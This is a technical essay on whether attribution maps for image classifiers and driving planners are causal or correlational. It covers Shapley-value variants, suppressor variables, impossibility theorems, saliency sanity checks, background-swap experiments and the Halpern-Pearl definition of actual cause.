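In the conditional column, learning that there are stripes raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1, because stripes always come with a person. If the person is already known, the stripes don't change it. The stripes' credit is the average of 1/2 and 0, which is 1/4. The map is correlational in the plain sense of the word, because a patch that the network ignores gets the same credit as the only patch it uses.

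The two columns correspond to different formulas. For a set T of known inputs, the conditional version averages f over the other inputs given that X_T = x_T. The interventional version is

E[Y | do(X_T = x_T)] = E[f(x_T, X_rest)]

where X_rest, the remaining inputs, keep their usual joint distribution whatever x_T is. Janzing and colleagues justify the second formula by separating the features of an object from the numbers that someone feeds into the algorithm. Whatever connects stripes and people in the world, the numbers fed into the network cause its output, so computing their effect requires no causal model of the street.

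*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes that the interventional version never credits an input that has no effect on the output, but that it runs the model on combinations of inputs unlike its training data. The conditional version avoids such combinations but needs a further model of how the inputs relate to one another. Some researchers also want to credit indirect influence, for example when an input the model ignores is a proxy for one it uses.

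*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats the two versions as answers to different questions. It recommends the interventional version for debugging and causal reasoning, provided that the inputs can be set independently, and the conditional version for measuring what an input predicts in the observed data. It also recommends that every paper reporting Shapley values state which version it used. That seems right, since both are called "Shapley values" and look the same as a heat map.

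Most attribution methods for images hide pixels behind a fixed colour, so they don't have this particular problem. It can return when a method fills the gaps realistically. If a generative model replaces a hidden person with whatever usually stands on the visible stripes, it will paint in another person, so the output stays at 1 and the map attributes that output to the stripes.

### Credit for pixels that carry no information about the label

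Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyse a complaint that sounds similar but leads somewhere else. Let z be the correct label, either +1 or −1, and let η be noise that has nothing to do with it. The network receives two inputs:

x₁ = z + η

x₂ = η

With weights of 1 and −1, the network's score is x₁ − x₂ = z, which is right every time. The second input contains no information about the label, but without it the network couldn't remove the noise from the first. Statisticians call such an input a *suppressor variable*.

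A street version might use the brightness of two patches of road, one that may have a painted stripe and the bare tarmac next to it, each measured relative to its average. The noise is the light falling on both. The tarmac's brightness doesn't indicate whether the first patch has a stripe, but the network needs it to distinguish white paint from strong sunlight. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues suggest in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) that lighting, weather and objects that block the view could all act as suppressors in image classification.

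Suppose the stripe is there and the light is strong, with z = 1 and η = 3. The inputs are then 4 and 3, and the score is 1. If we mask an input by replacing it with its average value, 0, the attributions are as follows.

| Method | Possible stripe, x₁ | Bare tarmac, x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients | 4 | −3 |
| Interventional Shapley values | 4 | −3 |
| Covariance of each input with the score ("pattern") | 1 | 0 |

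LIME's coefficients are proportional to the gradient here, so LIME credits the tarmac too. The conditional Shapley values don't fix the problem either, according to Wilming and colleagues. The smallest change that reaches the decision boundary moves the inputs from 4 and 3 to 3.5 and 3.5, so a counterfactual explanation would also involve the tarmac. Keeping only the top-ranked inputs may not help, because in other versions of the example the suppressor's weight is more than twice that of the informative input. An earlier benchmark paper, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), found in experiments that many popular methods performed poorly when suppressors were present.

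A common way to check a map is to delete the inputs it highlights and see whether the network performs worse. Deleting the tarmac does make this network perform worse, so the map passes. Haufe and colleagues therefore reject such checks as evidence that an explanation is correct. They propose a necessary condition, the statistical association property, which says that a method should give an input non-zero importance only if that input is statistically associated with the label.

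They worry about what people will do with the map. An engineer who sees bright tarmac may reject a network that works perfectly. In hiring, a model may put weight on an applicant's sex to remove its influence from another input, and an auditor who sees only the weight may think it adds that influence.

For a variant of the example with both weights equal to 1, Haufe and colleagues write that interventions on the suppressor would not affect the model's output. This is true of interventions in the world. In the street example, if the light increases from 3 to 5, the inputs become 6 and 5, and the score is still 1. But masking the tarmac in the original image, while leaving the other patch alone, raises the score from 1 to 4. A masking map therefore correctly shows that the network's output depends on that input.

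The methods that give the suppressor zero importance all use statistics of the training data, and the "pattern" method in the table is a covariance. Haufe and colleagues are in effect objecting that attribution maps aren't correlational enough, because the maps don't show which inputs correlate with the label. Janzing and colleagues object to crediting an input that doesn't affect the output. By their standard the tarmac should get its share of the credit, because it does affect the output.

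An engineer looking for spurious correlations needs to know both whether the classifier's output depends on a feature and whether that feature predicts the label in the training images. The three-patch classifier's output depends on the stripes, which predict the label in its training images, so it may be using them as a substitute for a person. If a network's output depends on tarmac that doesn't predict the label, the network is more likely to be using the tarmac to correct for the light.

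### Predicting the effect of other changes

Even an engineer who cares only about the network may expect too much of an attribution map. Suppose the map gives a pedestrian's coat an attribution of +1. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for an important family of methods, the engineer can't determine from the attribution alone whether making the coat slightly brighter would raise or lower the score.

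The theorem applies to methods that are both complete and linear. A *complete* method produces attributions that add up to the difference between the output for the image and the average output for the baseline. A method is *linear* in the theorem's sense if, whenever the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the attribution that its own function would give it. SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both conditions.

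Suppose a network f has one input x, whose actual value is 1 and whose baseline is 0. Completeness then requires the attribution to equal f(1) − f(0). Network A has f(x) = x, so the attribution is 1, and a slight increase in x raises the output. Network B's output rises steeply from 0 at x = 0 to 2 at x = 0.5, then falls in a straight line that passes through 1 at x = 1. Its attribution is also 1, but a slight increase in x lowers the output. The attribution depends only on the outputs at x = 0 and x = 1, whereas the engineer asked about the slope at x = 1.

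In general, one fixes an image, an input, a radius δ around the input's actual value, and two ways the network might behave within that radius, such as rising and falling. The theorem has two conditions:

- The input can vary continuously over a range wider than the radius, and the baseline puts some weight on values in that range but outside the radius.
- The class of possible networks is rich enough to contain ones that show either behaviour inside the radius and continue in straight-line pieces outside it. Ordinary ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

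Any rule for guessing the behaviour from the attributions then satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the rule's worst-case chance of being right when the network has the first behaviour, and sensitivity is its worst-case chance of being right when the network has the second. Tossing a coin gives 1/2 for each, which reaches the limit. For any local behaviour and any attribution, the proof constructs a network that has both.

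This is a worst-case result, and networks aren't trained to make their maps misleading, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks. They trained ten networks on each of three image datasets and tested whether attribution maps could show if increasing a pixel's value would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that pixel at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing. So did three methods the theorem doesn't cover: the plain gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. But the experiment changed only one pixel at a time, by up to a tenth of its range in the main runs and up to half in further runs, which gave similar results. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of hiding a whole leg or wheel, which is usually what someone reading an attribution map of a street scene wants to know.

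There are several ways around the theorem. If the network is linear, the attributions do reveal its behaviour. For sufficiently small changes to the input, the plain gradient is reliable because it measures their effect. Otherwise, one can make the changes of interest and rerun the network. In an example with ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues assume that the output can't change faster than the input, and calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect an output change of more than 1% over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so this method works only for narrow questions.

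*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a newer theorem with a similar name but a different subject. Its computer-checked proof shows that no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete when the inputs are collinear, meaning that they rise and fall together. Stripes and pedestrians could be nearly collinear in a set of training images.

### Maps that barely depend on the network

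A map can also fail more simply, by looking almost the same whatever network it is supposed to explain. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recomputing the map each time. If the map stays the same, it can't help anyone debug the network. The paper also compared maps from a network trained on randomly shuffled labels with maps from one trained on the correct labels.

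The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but Guided Backprop failed both. This variant of the gradient map discards negative slopes at each ReLU on the way back to the pixels, which makes the picture cleaner. Randomising the weights hardly changed its maps, which resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without training. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after many layers were randomised, but the signs of the attributions changed almost immediately, which a reader looking only at the bright areas would have missed.

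Some attribution methods multiply the gradient by the input, which copies the structure of the photograph into the map regardless of the model's weights (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*).

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) questioned the test itself in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They recast it as a causal question about how changing the network affects the map, and they argue that the choice of task confounds the answer. If every image contains one centred object, a random network's map may highlight that object, and so may a correct map of the trained network. They therefore built tasks in which correct maps of the trained network should differ from those of the random one. In one task, each image contained an object from each of two groups, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the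 first group determined the label. Guided Backprop highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the random one, so it passed the test.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) found two further problems with the randomisation test. First, the test rewards maps that differ before and after randomisation, so a method that produces random noise would score well. Second, randomising only the top layers leaves the lower ones working. If those lower layers don't respond to a lake in the background, the lake can't affect the output whatever the weights above them, so a faithful map should leave it dark both before and after randomisation. In the paper's experiments, Guided Backprop did badly on the randomisation test but clearly beat the plain gradient and integrated gradients on a test that hid parts of the image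 and compared the effect on the output with the map.

The test is still used, but more cautiously. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review, lists it as a measure of fidelity to the model, and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends it to detectors. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) acknowledges the objections and uses it as a "complementary diagnostic tool". One method it examined, SplitLRP, ranked the pixels almost identically after the last three layers were randomised. By contrast, *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) randomised a whole network and found that the regions its masking method selected before and after overlapped by only about 4% on average, over 100 images.

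The test is best used to raise suspicion about a map. If a task requires the trained network to use something different from what a random network uses, and the map stays the same when *all* the weights are randomized, then the map reflects the photograph and not what the network learned. A low similarity score between the maps before and after randomization doesn't show that the original map is right, and it can't be used to rank methods.

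### Masking as an intervention

The best reply to the charge that attribution maps are correlational is that some methods produce them by intervening on the image. Blacking out a patch sets its pixels to a chosen value, regardless of what was in the street or how the camera recorded it. LIME, RISE and interventional SHAP make many such changes and run the network again after each one. Choosing the masks at random serves the same purpose as random assignment in a medical trial. It ensures that hiding one region is not systematically associated with some other difference between the images, so any consistent change in the output is an effect of the masking.

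This makes the maps causal without any causal model of the street, as Janzing and colleagues argued for Shapley values. Even Karimi, who calls saliency maps correlation-based, classifies questions about how a model turns inputs into outputs as interventional. Gradient maps are causal in the same sense, although nobody alters the image to compute them, because the network's equations are known and the gradient gives the exact effect of a tiny intervention.

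The reply doesn't apply to conditional Shapley values or attention maps, which can fairly be called correlational. Conditional Shapley values give credit for correlations in the data, as in the stripes example. Attention maps don't measure the effect of any change to the image.

A better criticism of the others is that they answer a narrow causal question, often not the one the reader had in mind. In the three-patch example, the stripes have a Shapley value of 2 for the score with or without a bicycle in the image. When the stripes are masked, a person on a crossing keeps the label "pedestrian" if there is no bicycle, but if there is one, the score falls from 3 to 1 and the label is lost. The attribution is correct for both images, but the stripes are necessary for the label only in the one with the bicycle.

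The answer also depends on the masking value, because making a patch black and replacing it with bare tarmac are different interventions. LIME, RISE and SHAP also average over many images in which half the street is missing, while an accident investigator usually wants to know the effect of one change to an otherwise intact scene.

The criticism that attribution maps are correlational is strongest when the question is about the street rather than the image. An attribution map can be identical whether crossings attract pedestrians or busy roads have more of both, so it can't show whether painting a crossing on the road would have made the car recognise a pedestrian. Masking pixels can't show this either, because it changes the image after the camera has taken it, when the pedestrian has already decided where to walk.

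## Tests of attribution maps against known causes in road scenes

To check an attribution map, one has to know what the network relied on, and an ordinary photograph doesn't reveal that. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) gives the example of a bird species that appears in the images only in front of trees. The network may have learned to recognise the trees, so the map can't be judged by how well it matches an outline of the bird. Some researchers therefore build the training images themselves, so that they know which features could have helped the network. Others change something in the scene, measure the effect on the output, and compare the result with the map.

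### Traffic signs on matching and random backgrounds

Developers often check a classifier by laying an attribution map over the object's outline. They consider the classifier sound if most of the attribution falls on the object, and suspect a spurious correlation if much of it falls on the background. Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) tested this check on German traffic signs in *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*.

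The researchers rendered six datasets containing a total of 541,200 synthetic images of 82 classes of traffic sign. In three of them, each sign appears where it would most likely stand under German traffic regulations, so a warning about wild animals appears in the countryside and a warning about children in a town. In the other three, the software picked the surroundings at random from the same collection of 70 urban and 70 natural scenes. Within each group, the datasets differ in how much the camera angle varies. The researchers therefore knew whether the background contained information about the label, which is almost impossible to control in real photographs.

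They trained three networks on each dataset: ConvNeXt-Small and ConvNeXt-Tiny, which are two sizes of a fairly modern convolutional design, and the older ResNet50. They then computed maps with Kernel SHAP and Grad-CAM for 16,400 test images, all frontal views with matching backgrounds. Kernel SHAP used a 7 × 7 grid of squares and 1,000 masks per image. For each map, they calculated

share on the sign = positive attribution inside the sign's outline / positive attribution in the whole image

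These are the average shares for the networks trained on frontal views.

| Network | Method | Trained on random backgrounds | Trained on matching backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Small | Kernel SHAP | 0.659 | 0.633 |
| ConvNeXt-Small | Grad-CAM | 0.547 | 0.587 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | Kernel SHAP | 0.637 | 0.619 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | Grad-CAM | 0.815 | 0.687 |
| ResNet50 | Kernel SHAP | 0.742 | 0.731 |
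| ResNet50 | Grad-CAM | 0.919 | 0.904 |

A network that could learn from the background should have a lower share on the sign. Across all camera settings, Kernel SHAP gave this result in eight of nine comparisons and Grad-CAM in seven. One of the Grad-CAM exceptions is in the second row, where the share rises from 0.547 to 0.587. A developer who used only Grad-CAM on ConvNeXt-Small would have concluded that matching backgrounds made the network rely less on the background.

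The share depends much more on the choice of network and method than on the backgrounds. None of the networks trained on random backgrounds could learn anything about the sign from its surroundings, yet their Grad-CAM shares range from 0.547 to 0.919. A share of 0.63 therefore means little unless it can be compared with the share for a similar network whose training is known. Sielemann and colleagues consider the differences significant because the 95% confidence intervals are at most ±0.007, but these intervals cover only variation between images. Each share comes from a single trained network, so chance in the training could account for some of the differences. Kernel SHAP gives a difference in the same direction in eight of nine comparisons, which is better evidence.

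The effect on accuracy was tiny. On matching backgrounds, the ConvNeXt-Small networks trained on matching frontal views classified 99.89% of the test images correctly, compared with 99.88% for those trained on random backgrounds. On random backgrounds, the networks trained on matching views scored 99.80% and those trained on random backgrounds 99.83%. In a test set of 49,200 images, these gaps come to about five and fifteen images. They were systematic, however, as the networks trained on matching backgrounds did better on matching test images in every comparison. Real signs mostly stand where the regulations put them, so a network that uses the surroundings has a slight advantage on real roads and does worse only when a sign is in an unusual place.

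The researchers also trained networks on signs of a single shape. The share of attribution on the sign, measured with Kernel SHAP, rose for every network and every shape, by between 0.027 and 0.080. For ConvNeXt-Small and triangular signs, it rose from 0.58 to 0.66, nearly three times the largest difference from matching backgrounds under the same method. This is probably because a network has to find the edge between a sign and its surroundings to tell a triangle from a circle, so the pixels just outside the sign matter. If every sign is a triangle, the outline doesn't help. But the single-shape networks also had only 25 classes to distinguish instead of 82, which could also explain the rise. Separating the two explanations would require a network trained on 25 signs of mixed shapes.

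Attribution on the background therefore does not prove that a classifier is faulty. The network may be using the object's outline, or a link between signs and places that holds on real roads. It may also be correcting for the light, like the network that needed the bare tarmac to recognise a painted stripe. The map looks much the same in all these cases. To find out whether the background can mislead the network, one has to change the background and see whether the label changes.

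### Swapping the background

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted some of the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection, into nine broad classes, including vehicles, and separated the objects from their backgrounds. Networks trained on the backgrounds alone still classified about 40% to 50% of the test images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing.

They also pasted each object onto a background from another image, either of the same class or of a random class. Both versions contain traces of cutting and pasting, so the gap in accuracy between them should come from class information in the background. The gap was 13 to 22 percentage points for networks trained on the nine classes and 6 to 14 points for networks trained on all of ImageNet.

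For 87.5% of the objects, the researchers found at least one background that made a network output the background's class. This is a worst case because they searched for harmful backgrounds. A more relevant figure for ordinary use is about 35%, the share of images that a network trained on the original images classified correctly but got wrong once the object was on a random background.

Training on randomly swapped backgrounds made a network 17.3 points more accurate on such images but somewhat less accurate on the originals. The same trade-off occurs on a much smaller scale with Sielemann's traffic signs. Xiao and colleagues included attribution maps for two images, in which the network trained on swapped backgrounds highlighted more of the object. This matched the known difference in training, but two images were too few to show exceptions like those in the traffic-sign study. Across many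 networks, the more accurate ones were better at classifying both backgrounds alone and objects against misleading backgrounds, which is another reason not to treat every use of the background as a defect.

Newer networks also rely on backgrounds. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested 35 networks, including transformers and models trained on images together with text. With the object painted out, six representative networks still chose the right class out of 1,000 for an average of 13.3% of the images, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Putting the objects on plain backgrounds lowered the networks' accuracy by about 12 to 16 percentage points.

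Bersch and colleagues also ranked backgrounds by how much the original object differed from the one they pasted in. Accuracy was on average about 9 to 19 points lower for the least similar pairs than for the most similar, though it rose for a minority of backgrounds, more often human environments than natural ones. In one transformer, some misclassified images still contained many patches whose internal activity indicated the correct object. This evidence didn't carry through to the label, a failure that a map of important pixels could easily hide.

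Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, used the objects closest to those a car has to recognise. He cut vehicles and animals out of photographs and pasted them onto eight kinds of background. The table gives the change in accuracy for four kinds of vehicle, relative to the same objects on plain grey, averaged over 20 classifiers.

| Object | Best background for accuracy | Worst background for accuracy |
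|---|---|---|
| Car | sea, −9.4 points | concrete wall, −21.0 points |
| Bus | trees, −3.7 points | concrete wall, −16.0 points |
| Truck | sky, −0.5 points | sea, −21.4 points |
| Train | building, +1.3 points | sea, −3.8 points |

The sea was the most harmful background for trucks but the least harmful for cars. Concrete walls were the most harmful for cars, even though cars often pass them. Unfamiliar combinations of object and background therefore can't be the whole explanation, and some textures may make a car's outline harder to find. None of the eight backgrounds was a road, so the experiment didn't test how much a car's usual surroundings help.

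Li used these 20 classifiers to find the most harmful way to assign the eight backgrounds to the eight kinds of object. He then tested this assignment on other classifiers and new photographs. For the 14 classifiers that pasting alone hardly affected, accuracy was 43.7%, compared with 50.3% for random assignments. Classifiers with different designs evidently share some of the same weaknesses. However, most of the drop came from airplanes in front of buildings and trucks on the sea, which a self-driving car will rarely encounter.

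### Comparing attention with the effect of removing objects

The largest comparison from driving concerns a planner and not a classifier. *Attention Is Not Relevance* used PlanT 2.0, which receives a list of objects with their positions, headings and classes and outputs a planned speed and path. In more than 80,000 simulated scenes, the researchers removed one object at a time, ran the planner again, and calculated the object's relevance:

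R = max(Δv / 2.0 m/s, ADE / 1.5 m)

Here Δv is the change in planned speed, and ADE is the average distance between corresponding points on the old and new paths. An object counts as relevant if R is greater than 1. If removing a slow truck ahead raises the planned speed by 5 m/s and leaves the path almost unchanged, R is 2.5 and the truck counts as relevant. If removing a parked car changes the speed by 0.5 m/s and shifts the path by 0.6 m, R is 0.4 and the car doesn't count.

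The planner's output changes slightly when the same objects are listed in a different order, and the two divisors allow for this flaw. In 99% of cases, these meaningless changes were no larger than 2.0 m/s and 1.5 m. This makes the threshold strict, so an object that slows the car by 1.9 m/s (almost 7 km/h) counts as irrelevant if it hardly affects the path.

The planner has eight layers with eight sets of attention weights each, and the researchers tried three ways of combining them into one score per object. *Last* uses only the final layer's weights. *Sum* adds up the weights from all the layers. *Rollout* multiplies the layers' weights together to follow information through the network. For each method, they ranked the objects by score, found the first one whose score was more than β times the next, and classified that object and everything ranked above it as relevant.

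They then measured recall, the share of the relevant objects that attention identified, and precision, the share of the identified objects that were relevant. Last did worst on both at every value of β. Sum had higher recall than Rollout but lower precision. The researchers broke the results down by type of road only for Sum, using the β that gave the highest recall (1.1) and the β that gave the highest precision (2.0).

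| Measure | Straight road, one lane each way | Straight road, several lanes each way | Intersection, one lane each way | Intersection, several lanes each way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, one relevant object | 98.3% | 90.5% | 85.5% | 85.3% |
| Recall, two relevant objects | no such scenes | 48.6% | 48.1% | 47.6% |
| Precision, one object identified | 27.9% | 25.1% | 52.0% | 50.9% |
| Precision, two objects identified | 25.8% | 18.5% | 49.4% | 47.3% |

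On a straight single-lane road, attention almost always identified the relevant object, because that object is usually the vehicle directly ahead. But the vehicle ahead tends to get a high score whether or not it affects the plan, and nearly three quarters of the objects identified on such roads were irrelevant. The researchers suggest that this is because the planner learned to imitate a rule-based driver that sets its speed by the vehicle in front. In one intersection scene, attention identified a car ahead that was already leaving the intersection and missed another that was crossing the planned path.

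The cut-off rule may partly explain the recall figures for two relevant objects. If four objects have attention scores of 0.40, 0.35, 0.10 and 0.09, the rule selects two with a β of 2.0, because the first large enough drop comes after the second object. With a β of 1.1, the small drop from 0.40 to 0.35 is already enough, so the rule selects only one. Selecting one object limits recall to 50% when two are relevant, and all three figures in that row are just below 50%. Attention may still have ranked both relevant objects at the top in many of those scenes.

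Removal is also an imperfect reference, because it can miss a cause when another object would have had the same effect. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo, 2026) gives the example of two approaching cars that each keep a vehicle waiting at a junction. Some of the objects that attention seemed to identify wrongly may have been causes of this kind. If the planner has random elements, the measured importance of an object can also change between runs. In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) painted objects out of real camera images and measured the change in a planned trajectory. Only 5.7% of the objects kept exactly the same rank of importance across three random seeds.

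Testing attention maps by intervention goes back to Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*. Their network predicted steering from dashcam video, using an attention map with 10 × 20 cells. They scattered 500 points over the image, with more points where attention was higher, and grouped nearby points into blobs. They then blacked out one blob at a time and checked whether the steering prediction got worse. If it didn't, they called the blob spurious and removed it from the map. Spurious blobs made up 62% of all blobs in one dataset and 58% in another.

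Kim and Canny explain that a network that works well attends to many things that have no effect because its attention has to cover everything that *might* matter. Their network attended to trees and bushes in places where road signs often stand, because it had to check for signs there. On this account, high attention to a bush is not a fault in the network, but a passenger could wrongly conclude that the car turned because of the bush.

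Their filter makes an attention map much more informative but requires one more run of the network per blob. However, if two blobs each suffice to keep the steering the same, blacking out either one has no effect, so the filter removes both. It could also discard a region that had been misleading the network, because masking that region would improve the steering and the test looks for a *worse* prediction.

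### Whether people can find a planted fault

A map that correctly highlights a spurious feature helps only if the person looking at it notices the feature. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this with planted spurious signals in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained classifiers on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, after adding a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

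To confirm that a network relied on the signal, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. The network counted as faulty if more than 85% of these images switched to the class associated with the signal. For a sound network, the share that switched had to stay below 10% for every signal and class.

When the researchers knew about the tag and chose images that contained it, the attribution maps of the faulty networks highlighted it, but the maps of sound networks often did too. The researchers scored each map by its similarity to an ideal map that marks only the tag, where 1 means identical. For the dog photographs, the plain gradient scored 0.71 on faulty networks and 0.76 on sound ones, so a developer could not tell from the maps which network used the tag. Integrated gradients distinguished the networks better on the hand X-rays, scoring 0.67 on faulty networks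 and 0.46 on sound ones. None of the methods reliably revealed a network's dependence on the blur, which affects a large area and has no obvious shape.

The researchers then recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one group that the classifier might rely on spurious signals and gave the other group no warning. Some participants saw averaged-gradient maps from SmoothGrad, some saw the training images with the most influence on the output, and some saw results from TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a user-specified concept. A control group saw only the classifier's predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

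| Explanation | Sound network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Faulty network, no warning | Faulty network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective for people who had received no warning, but the medians suggest that attribution maps raised some doubt, though not enough for people to reject the faulty network. People who saw SmoothGrad maps gave that network a median rating of 3, one point below both their rating of the sound network and the control group's rating of the faulty one. Warning people who saw the maps didn't help. Only warned participants with TCAV gave the faulty network a median rating below the middle of the scale, and TCAV can test for the tag only if someone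 already suspects it.

The paper also cites a large user study by Nguyen and colleagues (2021), which found attribution maps no more effective than showing people the most similar training images. Neither experiment used street scenes. An engineer who knows roads well might notice a suspicious highlight more easily than a participant judging dog breeds, but the traffic-sign results suggest the engineer might also see faults that aren't there.

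*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general pessimism about attribution maps. It argues that some explanation methods may be effective even when the signal is unknown, and proposes a score for comparing different types of method on this task. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) divides each image into meaningful regions, averages the attribution within each region, and collects the results from many images in a table. In its experiments, the tables exposed shortcuts that appeared in only a small fraction of the images, and others that an ordinary performance test might miss because they hardly affected accuracy. Developers still have to decide whether a region should matter.

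Combining maps won't help if the feature that explains an error isn't in the image. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network learned to recognise sheep by a red patch that the researchers had planted in the training images. It then classified a sheep without the patch as a cow. Grad-CAM couldn't highlight the missing patch. The researchers found it by identifying the training images that had most influenced the decision and mapping which of their pixels were responsible. Those images showed sheep with the patch.

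The same problem arises when the three-patch classifier labels an image of a person pushing a bicycle across an unmarked road. The image has no stripes to mask, so stripes get an attribution of 0, although adding them would change the label to "pedestrian".

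## What a causal explanation of a classification must specify

Adding stripes to the scene can reveal that their absence affects the label, which hiding patches can't do. Anyone explaining the label must therefore first decide which changes to the scene the explanation should cover.

In the philosopher James Woodward's general account of explanation, a successful explanation lets us answer a "what-if-things-had-been-different question" about how the outcome would have changed if the factors it cites had been different. In *Causal Explanations and XAI*, Beckers (2022) aims to turn this account into formal definitions for machine learning.

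Suppose an engineer reports that a classifier labelled a person pushing a bicycle "bicycle" because of the wheels. By Woodward's standard, the engineer must be able to say what would have happened without the wheels. This requires specifying what counts as the wheels, what would have replaced them, what else would have changed with them, and which other label is being contrasted with "bicycle". The engineer must also say whether the claim is that the wheels were necessary for the label, that they were sufficient for it, or that wheels make it more likely on average.

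### What to change and what to compare it with

In an explanation, "the wheels" could refer to a set of pixels, an object in a bounding box, a concept such as "has spokes", or a number inside the network that rises when the image contains round shapes. Pixels have exact values that anyone can set, but a list of 900 pixels explains little to a person. Objects and concepts are easier to understand, but it is less clear what changing them involves.

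*Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* uses total cholesterol to illustrate the problem. The total combines types of cholesterol that affect the heart differently, so the effect of raising it depends on which type increases. "Remove the cyclist" is ambiguous in the same way. In the three-patch example, the score is 3 and the label is "pedestrian" when all the patches are visible. If we remove the person and leave the bicycle on the crossing, the score falls to 0 and the classifier no longer labels the image "pedestrian". If we remove the bicycle too, the score is 2, and the classifier labels the empty crossing "pedestrian".

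The choice of what replaces the removed pixels also matters. Woodward requires an intervention to be "surgical", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains as a change that can reach the effect only through the supposed cause. Giving patients a drug fails this test if they recover because of the placebo effect. Covering a pedestrian with a black rectangle may fail it too, because the rectangle's own sharp edges may change the label. The rectangle is a surgical intervention on the pixel values but a poor one on whether the scene contains a pedestrian.

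In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) replace the single masking value with a masking function, which can take the new pixels from another image. They also define a stricter kind of explanation that must hold for every masking function in a chosen set. An engineer still has to choose the replacements, but this approach makes that choice explicit.

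The engineer also needs a contrast, because "why bicycle?" may mean "why bicycle and not pedestrian?" or "why bicycle and not vehicle?". Suppose the scores are 5 for bicycle, 4 for pedestrian and 1 for vehicle, and masking the wheels lowers the bicycle score to 3 without affecting the others. The label then changes to "pedestrian", so the wheels explain why the classifier chose "bicycle" over "pedestrian", but not why it chose "bicycle" over "vehicle", since bicycle still scores higher than vehicle. Beckers adds a contrast for the cause, writing that an outcome depends on one value *rather than* another. For example, wheels might make a difference compared with bare road but not compared with a pushchair.

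Finally, a causal explanation must specify the relation between cause and label. For example, a person on a striped crossing with no bicycle scores 5, and the question is whether the stripes were responsible for the label "pedestrian".

- They were not necessary, because masking them leaves a score of 3.
- They were sufficient, because they score 2 with everything else masked.
- On average, they have an effect of 50 percentage points in scenes without wheels, if half of those scenes show a person.

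Even "sufficient" needs a qualification. The person is enough for the label if we mask everything else, but not if we then add wheels, which lower the score to 1. Kelly and Chockler found the same in a real network. A small set of pixels from a photograph of a ladybug was enough for the class "ladybug", and so was the whole photograph. But adding at most 20 more of the photograph's pixels to the small set changed the class to "eft", a young newt.

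### When no single removal changes the label

The most natural test of a cause is to remove it and see whether the outcome changes, which lawyers call the but-for test. In the image with a score of 5, masking the person leaves a score of 2 and masking the stripes leaves 3. The label is "pedestrian" either way, so neither patch counts as a cause under this test. Yet masking both patches lowers the score to 0 and removes the label.

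Philosophers call this *overdetermination*. The example in Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, is a forest fire in which lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, when either would have been enough. The paper contains the third version of a definition that Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist, first published with Judea Pearl in 2001. One or more facts, written X = x, are an *actual cause* of an outcome φ in a given causal model and situation if they meet three conditions:

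1. X = x and φ both actually occurred.
2. There is another setting x′ of X, and possibly a set W of other variables that we freeze at their actual values w, such that changing X to x′ prevents φ. In symbols, [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.
3. No smaller selection of the facts in X = x meets conditions 1 and 2.

For the image with a score of 5, let X be the person and the stripes together. Both are visible and the label is "pedestrian", so condition 1 holds. Masking both removes the label without freezing anything, so condition 2 holds. Masking only one does not remove the label, so condition 3 holds. The pair is therefore the cause, and Halpern calls each member "part of a cause". He notes that what we call causes in everyday language are often parts of causes under this definition.

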